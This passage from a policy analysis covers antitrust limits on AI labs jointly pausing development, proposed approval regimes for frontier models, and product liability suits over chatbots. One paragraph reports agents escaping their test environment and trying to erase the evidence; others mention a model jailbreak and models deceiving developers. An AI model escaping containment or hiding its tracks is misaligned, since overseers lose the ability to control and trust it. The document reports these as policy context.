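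Companies have a stronger antitrust defense when they can describe safety as a benefit to competition. For instance, if they all use the same test, customers can compare their models and choose the safer one. This argument is a good defense of common tests, but it does little to justify an agreement to keep the models off the market.

### Pacing agreements in order of risk

The six agreements below are listed from least to most legal risk for the companies. Courts have not ruled on any of them for AI, so the order is a judgment based on older cases.

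| Agreement | Legal risk | What would raise or lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | Higher if the reports reveal prices, customers or release plans |
| Common test standards | Low | Higher if members design the tests to keep a rival out |
| A shared evaluator | Low to moderate | Higher if the evaluator carries one company's plans to another |
| Agreed safety thresholds | Moderate to high | Lower if each company decides for itself what to do after a failed test |
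| Agreed release dates | High | Little, because customers wait longer by agreement |
| Caps on training compute | High | Little, because the companies agree to do less research |

Companies that share incident reports learn about a danger, but each still decides on its own what to do about it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already has an information-sharing agreement. In comments to the antitrust agencies, the investment firm a16z (2026) asked them to protect the sharing of information about AI misuse, but to keep treating exchanges about companies' future "innovation plans" as highly suspect. An engineer who tells a rival how a model escaped its test environment runs little antitrust risk, but probably should not disclose that the company's next model will be late.

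Common tests are similar, as long as the companies write them honestly. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code. The Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's antitrust claim stand. AI companies would risk a similar suit if they wrote a test that only their own models could pass.

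A shared evaluator poses little risk if it only checks that each company keeps its own promises. The risk grows if its findings about one company oblige another to stop. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. Research resumes once the developers meet agreed safety thresholds. They described four versions, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assessed under antitrust law:

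- If each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court may call it a limit on output and condemn it per se.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the companies have a better argument for the rule of reason. They could still lose, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work.
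- If a law requires the pause, developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

The separate contracts with an auditor resemble *Interstate Circuit*, with the auditor in the cinema operator's role. Each developer would know that the others had accepted the same terms, and would probably not sign unless the others did.

Agreements on release dates and compute caps are the riskiest because they directly limit what companies sell or how much research they do. Companies would choose a compute cap because they expected it to slow improvement, which weakens any defense a developer could argue that the cap leaves it free to improve its models through better methods. Felstead also points out that a serious pause needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating to work, and that all of these help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

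### Routes that need no new statute

Miller, a lawyer, thinks the debate over antitrust waivers understates what companies can already do together, but notes that the existing avenues provide "different degrees of protection and oversight". These differences are large, and the avenues that give companies the most protection cover the least pacing.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter by describing what it plans to do. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue or that it will, or it may decline to say. A favorable letter describes only the department's present intentions and does not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that both procedures often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have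 just found a dangerous flaw. A letter would better suit a standing arrangement, such as a shared evaluator, where delay matters less. Felstead suspects that companies have not asked because the department might decline to answer and leave them more exposed than before.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects companies that do joint research under a contract. A court must judge their work under the rule of reason, and if they notify the government, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. Joint work on testing methods would probably qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a participant's products, and Felstead concludes that a development pause may not be covered. The act also protects standards bodies while they develop standards, but not the companies that take part in those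 bodies.

Companies have the strongest protection from antitrust law when they petition the government together. The Supreme Court held in the *Noerr* case of 1961 that railroads could campaign jointly for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, even if that was their purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore draft a bill for mandatory pacing and lobby for it together, but antitrust law does not allow them to slow down together in the meantime to pressure Congress. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers for poor defendants in Washington who had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The lawyers were also seeking a new law, but the boycott they used to get it was itself a restraint of trade.

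Each company can also act alone and hope that the others follow. This is lawful under *Twombly*, but what executives say about it can create legal risk. The FTC can pursue an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had proposed an end to a price war during a call with investors. Anthropic's conditional offer in June to pause was very different from a price proposal, and the company was also addressing governments and the public. Still, it is safer for a company to announce only what it will do, without saying what it wants from its competitors in return.

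The President could do more under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets him approve voluntary agreements among companies to help the national defense. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. Trump's signature on the White House accord of September, in which six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, does not by itself give them that defense. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court answered that informal approval gave no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain it.

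### What a statutory waiver would add

According to Huamani, Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in discussions between the labs but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A bill already before Congress, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would go further. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 23 July, and members of both parties introduced it in the House.

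The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from the antitrust laws. Companies could exchange information and help about certain AI security risks, including theft by foreign adversaries, help with biological or cyber weapons, and a serious loss of human control. They could also make agreements to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI in order to reduce those risks. The exemption would thus cover everything in the table above, even compute caps, if the companies met its conditions:

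- Before they begin a joint delay, they must send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.
- In court, they must prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was their "exclusive purpose", with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose.
- The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement that fails this test, or one that is reasonably likely to increase the security risks overall.

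Unlike a business review letter, the exemption would be a defense against private suits as well as federal ones, but it would not prevent those suits. The companies would have to prove their purpose in court, perhaps after handing over years of internal messages. A plaintiff would search those messages for evidence that an executive welcomed the money a pause would save.

The supervision is also lighter than it first appears. Companies must notify the Justice Department but need not wait for its approval. The bill sets no time limit on a joint delay. It also exempts the notices from public disclosure, so a startup harmed by an agreement might never learn its terms. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts as still prohibited, but the bill's clause to that effect applies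 only to exchanges of information and help. For joint delays, the bill relies on the "exclusive purpose" test to exclude such conduct.

Congress has considered several versions of an antitrust exemption for joint slowdowns. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that would have protected exchanges of information to coordinate delays. The July bill protects the agreements themselves. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense legislation earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted an exemption by the start of December.

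### Testing the cartel objection

Sacks objected that a waiver would let the companies form a cartel. In the same post, which Hendrix (2026) quotes in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, he argued that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face incident, he thought it was "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some power for reliability. If he is right, each company has a reason to be careful even without an agreement. That could explain a delay of a few weeks, but it gives little reason to expect a company to stop for a year while its rivals continue.

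Senator Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from the antitrust laws, because they could collude and stifle competition. His concern is reasonable, because the companies asking for the exemption would profit from spending less on training, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is sincere or motivated by profit. Unlike an ordinary cartel, a pause among the leaders would give smaller developers time to catch up. But the leaders might respond by demanding that newcomers accept the same limits, which would protect the leaders' position.

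The Just Security article supports the other side with evidence about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American labs want to stop Chinese companies from doing this to their models. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to spot such copying, and that they had not discussed ways to stop it at all. People who helped develop the proposal behind the Schiff–Banks bill wrote the article, and the forum speaks for companies that would benefit from the bill. Still, the example matters because an exchange about foreign misuse should be among the safest on the list. It suggests that company lawyers are more cautious than the law requires, and clearer guidance from the agencies could partly fix this.

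OpenAI's position supports Sacks on this easier work. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said the company did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin giving the public confidence. But the companies have good reason to fear that a binding joint delay would violate antitrust law. If they followed Sacks's advice by signing a contract not to build superintelligence, that would be close to the clearest violation they could commit. They would need an exemption first, unless Congress imposed the limit itself.

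The administration has shown little sympathy. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics outside the administration agree, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

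Guidance has more support than an exemption. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked for specific advice on AI safety. Simply restoring the old guidelines would not help much, because their main safe harbor covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and the leading developers together would exceed that. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gathered the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One expert warned that if agencies began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon face demands to weigh other social goals.

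New guidelines from the antitrust agencies could reassure the lawyers who now discourage researchers from sharing incident reports or designing tests together, but they could not make a joint delay legally safe, because they would not bind courts or private plaintiffs. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, so Congress passed an exemption the following year.

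## How a government approval process would work

Companies do not violate antitrust law by obeying a statute that makes them wait, so an approval process would avoid the legal danger of a joint delay. Its supporters usually compare it to two American agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, examines whether the drug model suits AI and finds two linked powers at the model's core. The regulator makes a company experiment on its product before selling it, and can then refuse permission because of the results. A license that anyone can get by paying a fee requires no experiments, and many safety inspections don't affect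 whether a company may sell a new product.

### The steps from application to withdrawal

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adapts the FAA's procedure to AI models. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes a lighter system that differs from Salvador's at almost every step.

Computing power is a convenient trigger for the approval process because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters in the model and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic would cover developers that train models above that level and either earn more than $500 million a year from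 AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which would exempt small companies. A test of capability would track the danger more closely, but nobody can measure what a model can do until at least part of its training is over. Anthropic suggests adding a capability test later, because developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

Under Salvador's plan, a developer would apply before training by describing the model, giving a timeline, forecasting the model's capabilities and showing that it had taken agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would publish a risk report every six months, and a system card describing a model's capabilities and test results whenever they released a substantially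 stronger model. They would not have to apply before training.

Developers can run the tests while officials check them, or the law can assign testing to a government laboratory or a licensed private evaluator. Anthropic proposes that developers test their own models and also hire at least one independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report and have access to the strongest models. Because a developer could choose a lenient evaluator, Anthropic also suggests that an agency rate evaluators and assign good ones at random in important cases.

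**The model must meet a testable standard.** "Safe" is too vague to test. Salvador's line-by-line list could require, among other things, that experts fail to extract instructions for a biological weapon in a set number of hours. Anthropic would ask whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards working. It limits the question to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

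A deadline means little unless the law also specifies what happens when the agency misses it. In 1938 Congress gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug, after which the company could normally start selling it. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a drug before the company could sell it. After that change, agency delays kept drugs off the market instead of exposing patients to drugs the FDA hadn't finished reviewing.

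If the agency refused to approve a model, the developer would normally fix the problem and apply again, or challenge the decision in court. In one version of Anthropic's plan, the agency would have to ask a judge to block a model. In an emergency it could block the model first, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set time.

Salvador would attach conditions to each approval, including continued safety measures after release. The FDA's record suggests that such conditions need firm enforcement. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of the 85 required follow-up studies five years later. A regulator that withdraws approval can make a developer switch off a model hosted on the developer's own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that others have already downloaded, so it has to stop such a model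 before release.

### Carpenter's conditions

Drug approval works partly because the regulator can identify the product and the company responsible, knows which harms to look for and how to estimate their likelihood, and can observe development, experiments and results. These conditions summarize a list Carpenter wrote in January 2024. Frontier AI now meets some of them better than others.

The companies that would need approval are easy to identify. Carpenter thought the cost of training might leave only a few dominant developers, which would make approval more practical. So far there are only a few, and the White House needed only five developers to sign its September accord.

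An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug is a molecule that stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, but developers update their models constantly, and customers can adapt a model cheaply by training a small set of additional parameters. Requiring approval for every variant would overwhelm the agency, while requiring it only for the original could let a dangerous variant escape review. Models that help build other models would make this problem worse. Carpenter suggests a standard set of tests that regulators can adapt to new variants, which would make the problem manageable but not easy.

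Frontier AI is furthest from meeting the condition about known harms. Doctors know that drugs can damage the liver, and they can count the patients affected. Regulators have no comparable record for loss of control over an AI system. Even for a harm they can define, testing gives limited assurance. If testers run a model 3 million times without a catastrophic failure, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in a million (roughly three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a model given a billion tasks could still fail a thousand times. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in real use as it did in the tests.

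One alternative is to attack the model, much as bank regulators test whether a bank would survive a crisis. But Carpenter knows of no financial regulator that requires such a test before a company releases a product. He also recommends "speculative pathology", in which people and AI systems describe harms that have not yet happened, because regulators may otherwise assume that the worst past disaster is the worst possible one. He adds that a horrifying scenario does not by itself justify the strictest rule.

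A regulator could probably detect very large training runs from outside, because they use so many chips and so much electricity, but it could not easily see how a company uses a model internally. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in incidents between May and July, then tried to erase the evidence. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated on terms that OpenAI set. Carson heads an advocacy group that favors regulation, but the example supports his point that inspectors need a legal right of access.

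Carpenter does not rule out approval. Drug regulation developed gradually, starting with a 1906 law that let officials remove products only after they went on sale. He suggests that governments could begin with registration and incident reports, then use what they learn to design stricter rules. He also thinks AI rules would be easier to reverse than drug rules, because professions and industries have not yet organized around them.

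### Amodei's proposals in June and November

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported disclosure laws, because it did not yet know what form the dangers would take. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software vulnerabilities had changed his mind. He compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed requiring tests by a qualified third party for the four dangers in Anthropic's framework. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. He added that stronger rules might be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Amodei's proposal with one OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a release.

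The accompanying framework is weaker than the comparison with airplanes suggests. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Under the enforcement option Anthropic describes, an agency could act on any of these grounds:

- The developer failed to publish the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
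- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. But a developer could release a model without waiting for approval. A possible safeguard in this option would stop the agency from relying on its own opinion of the risk. Officials who disagreed with a reassuring evaluation could then do little unless they could fault the evaluator or the test conditions.

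Amodei's second pacing essay, in November, extended the plan to models that never leave the company. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details of the five principles:

1. **Risk assessment** is a disclosure rule. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
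2. **Testing and auditing** combines an audit with a power to block. Government agencies or organizations they license would test the models, and the government could stop a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators** would carry out a continuous audit.
4. **A speed limit** is a delay. Amodei suggests a waiting period during which a developer could not use a much stronger model to help build the next one.
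5. **Pacing the frontier** is also a form of delay, because the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Only the second principle could create an approval process, and only if developers had to wait for an answer. If they could proceed unless the government objected, the government would have a veto but developers would not need its permission. The difference would matter most when the agency was understaffed. Amodei wants a defined administrative procedure, to prevent what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

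A waiting period would be easier to run than a safety review, because an official would not have to decide whether a model was safe. Every developer would wait the same number of days. Someone would still have to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, and the wait would achieve little if the developer did not use it to look for problems.

The fifth principle is the least developed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. To enforce that, a regulator would have to predict a model's capabilities before training or monitor them during training. Salvador's training authorization would do both, so the fifth principle may require more government permission than the second.

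Amodei would make the federal law mainly a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas, as Lotz reports.

### The laws in force

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires an official to approve a model before release.

| Law | Main duties | Official approval before release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
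| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar disclosure duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | For the most powerful models, notify the European Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain security | No |

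The three state laws require disclosure, and Illinois also requires an audit. New York requires developers to register, but registration does not involve a judgment about their models. The EU act gives officials more power. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model. The act will also require outside certification for certain high-risk products, such as some medical devices that contain AI, but this requirement applies to the finished product, not the general-purpose model inside it.

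*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, compared these rules with failed bills. It found that modest measures resembling existing industry practice became law, while the strictest proposals did not. California's governor vetoed one of the strictest, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but even this bill let the developer judge first whether a model posed that risk.

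Congress has considered similar measures. A draft bill released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent audits and incident reports, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, except those who mainly develop or evaluate it. An approval rule using this definition would not cover a company's internal use, where the Hugging Face incident began. A June executive order told agencies to create a classified process for assessing frontier models, but Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that the process was formally voluntary.

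The government has nonetheless required permission once, under export law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States, which led the company to switch off both models. Officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way to get around its safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments."

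Fortune (2026) reported that the department first restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners. On 30 June it dropped the license requirement, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government can therefore already demand approval in some circumstances, and a company might reasonably prefer a statute with published standards and deadlines. This complicates Sacks's claim that developers are asking for an approval process they do not need.

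### The case for approval

A company that chooses to slow down does not slow its rivals. Amodei argues that rules should be mandatory because, even if most developers behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. An approval rule would restrain that company too, as long as the penalty for ignoring it exceeded the profit from racing.

Approval can also prevent a first disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after testing its flavor, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, whose deaths a simple toxicity test would have prevented. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining bottles, which inspectors could not do with copies of an open-weight model. The next year Congress required companies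 to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

Carpenter observes that drug companies earn much of their profit from new products, so even a successful company has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the agency that must approve its next product. Drug companies also run more experiments than they otherwise would. Frontier AI developers depend on new products at least as much as drug companies do.

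This process only works if the tests can find the danger. The poison in the elixir was easy to detect, but a model's tendency to deceive its developers may be harder to detect. Customers might also be less careful with a dangerous model if an agency had approved it.

### Capture, delay and expertise

Established companies may shape an approval process to keep out competitors. Sacks made this objection to Amodei's November plan. Scientific American had already noted that Anthropic's June call for a pause came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares, and that skeptics saw such warnings as a business strategy. High thresholds would partly address the problem, since a startup below Anthropic's revenue and spending limits would pay nothing. Evaluators could also be funded from a common pool and wait before taking jobs with companies they had examined. But these measures would not stop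 large developers from lobbying for tests that their own models already pass. By Carpenter's analysis, approval is easiest to run when there are only a few large companies, but those companies are also the best placed to influence the regulator. Publishing the proposed standards and letting smaller rivals challenge them in court would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

Approval would also delay useful products. Amodei himself complains that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and fears that medicines discovered with AI will overwhelm it. Frontier models change much faster than drugs. If six developers each submitted five models a year and each review took 60 days, the agency would have about five reviews under way at any time (30 × 60 ÷ 365). With fewer than five review teams, its backlog would grow. Supporters can reply that some delay is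 the purpose of pacing, and that delaying every developer leaves their relative positions much the same. Testing during training, as Salvador proposes, would shorten the wait at the end. The law could also limit full reviews to models that are substantially more capable than those already approved. The remaining delay would still harm customers, including defenders who want a new model to find weaknesses in their own software.

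Officials may also lack the knowledge to judge the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what such a system would need has yet to be built. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not exist, and it would not require developers to hire an evaluator until six months after a law passed. The reply is that regulators and scientists can learn together. Drug testing became more rigorous partly because the FDA required it, and the laboratories that study frontier models would grow if the law created steady demand for their work. This argument supports requiring tests now, though it does little to justify trusting a new agency's approval in its first year.

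### Foreign developers and open weights

An American agency can ban a foreign company from selling a model in the United States, but it cannot stop the company from training one abroad. If a Chinese developer published powerful weights online, Americans could download them even if the agency had banned them. Strict rules might also drive research to countries with weaker ones. Carpenter thinks shared international rules would matter more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model can spread so widely.

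Stanton reports that Amodei would slow foreign rivals while regulating American companies. He would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop Chinese developers from renting computing power remotely, and protect American models from theft and copying. These measures could preserve a lead for a while, but they would do less about models that foreign developers have already published. The history of drug regulation is somewhat encouraging. Europe once had looser rules than the United States, but Carpenter notes that it moved toward the stricter American approach. However, drug makers need access to patients and pharmacies, while someone who publishes model weights for free has no sales to lose.

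### Constitutional and administrative challenges

A developer could argue that an approval rule violates the First Amendment's free speech protections. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think courts would probably protect the training methods that engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. The text a person produces with a model probably counts as that person's speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a license to publish encryption source code, but the court later withdrew the decision.

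If the First Amendment applies, a licensing system is a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. Courts are hostile to such restraints but allow some licensing systems with proper safeguards. The safeguards Mark and Scher list are clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. The June export order would have looked weak by these standards, since Anthropic said it had received no detailed justification.

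The legal standard would also depend on what the tests are for. A rule against models that can break into computers by themselves looks like a regulation of conduct, so the government would have to show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. A rule against models that explain how to make a biological weapon depends on the content of their answers, so the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods of resolving conflict, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison is imperfect, because the Court stressed that people could still speak independently of the groups, and a developer that publishes weights for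 everyone is not working with terrorists. An approval process limited to dangerous capabilities has a reasonable chance of being upheld, but one that let officials reject a model for its political opinions would almost certainly be struck down.

Administrative law poses a more immediate problem. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. A president therefore probably could not create a general licensing system for AI by reinterpreting an old statute. Even with a new law, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and defend the result in court, which can take years. Mark and Scher worry that this is too slow for AI. Congress could write the first thresholds and deadlines into the statute and give the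 agency a faster procedure for updating them. But giving the agency more discretion to keep up with the technology would make it harder for developers to know in advance what they had to prove.

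## Whether an AI model is a product, and what makes it defective

Sacks expects product liability law to make developers careful without an approval process. That law covers only products, and judges have long disagreed about whether software counts as one. A federal judge in Florida partly answered the question for an AI chatbot in 2025, but the chatbot's company settled before any jury heard the case.

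Judges developed much of product liability law case by case, and many of them draw on the Restatements, summaries of American law from the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and lawyers. A plaintiff generally has to prove five things:

1. The thing that caused the harm is a product.
2. The defendant makes, sells or distributes such products as a business. A free chatbot that draws people toward a paid subscription probably qualifies. A developer that gives away model weights has a better argument that it sold nothing.
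3. The product was defective when it left the defendant's control.
4. The defect caused the harm. The harm would not have happened without it, and the connection is close enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible.
5. The law compensates that kind of harm. Physical injury and damage to other property usually count, but financial loss alone usually does not.

### Goods, services and information

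The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if people distribute and use them similarly enough, but services do not. Courts developed strict liability for mass-produced goods, whose maker can test a design once and spread the cost of injuries over every sale. Doctors and architects work for each client individually, so courts ask only whether they took reasonable care. A chatbot resembles both a mass-produced good and a professional service, because millions of people use the same model but each gets answers written for them.

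Courts also tend not to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, partly because strict liability might discourage people from sharing ideas. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court said charts were different because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. It added that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. By this reasoning, a chatbot's advice about mushrooms would probably not count as a product, but a model that steers a machine might.

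*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed the few decisions on software and found that courts most often seemed to treat it as a product only when it is part of a physical one. Courts had already begun to disagree. In 2022 a Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver sued, claiming that the app had distracted the driver. In 2023 a California state court said Facebook was more like a service. The same year a federal court in California examined social media platforms feature by feature and let claims proceed over the lack of parental controls and screen-time limits.

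*A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) argues that product liability should cover AI. Judges have extended product liability before, notably to cars and online commerce, by asking who could prevent the harm most cheaply. For a flaw in a model, that is often the developer. Sharkey also values lawsuits because they reveal information about new risks that regulators can later use to write rules. She therefore sees liability partly as preparation for regulation, whereas Sacks offers it as an alternative.

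### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters. He became attached to a character based on one from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with it. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go forward.

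The defendants said the app was a service. They also argued, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, that strict liability did not apply to software because it is not a tangible good. Conway looked instead at what each complaint was about. Garcia objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not check ages, offered no way to report problems, gave the characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway ruled that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in its design, but not insofar as they arose from the ideas or expressions in it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes this as extending the social media approach to standalone AI.

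On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they add up to a plausible claim, so surviving the motion is not a finding of liability. Garcia had not yet had to prove that the app was defective or that it caused her son's death. A federal trial judge's reading of Florida law also does not bind other courts, even in Florida.

No appeals court reviewed the ruling. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Conway declined in July 2025 to certify an early appeal. Character.AI later settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories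 like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope".

Conway's distinction between design and expression is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a social network. On a social network, another person writes the harmful message and the company designs the feed that delivers it. A chatbot's developer also shapes the message through training, so making the design safer would often mean changing what the model says. An age check is clearly a design feature, but a claim that the model should have refused to discuss suicide concerns both design and expression, and another judge could reasonably treat it as either.

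### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their teenage son, Adam, killed himself. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Other families later sued too, and in California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge coordinated the Raines' suit with 11 others. Despite its name, the order does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

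The table also includes *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia radio host sued over a false accusation that ChatGPT had invented.

| Case | Court and date | Stage | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Federal court, Middle District of Florida, 21 May 2025 | Motion to dismiss | The app is a product for claims about its design |
| *Walters* | Gwinnett County Superior Court, Georgia, May 2025 | Summary judgment | OpenAI wins a defamation suit |
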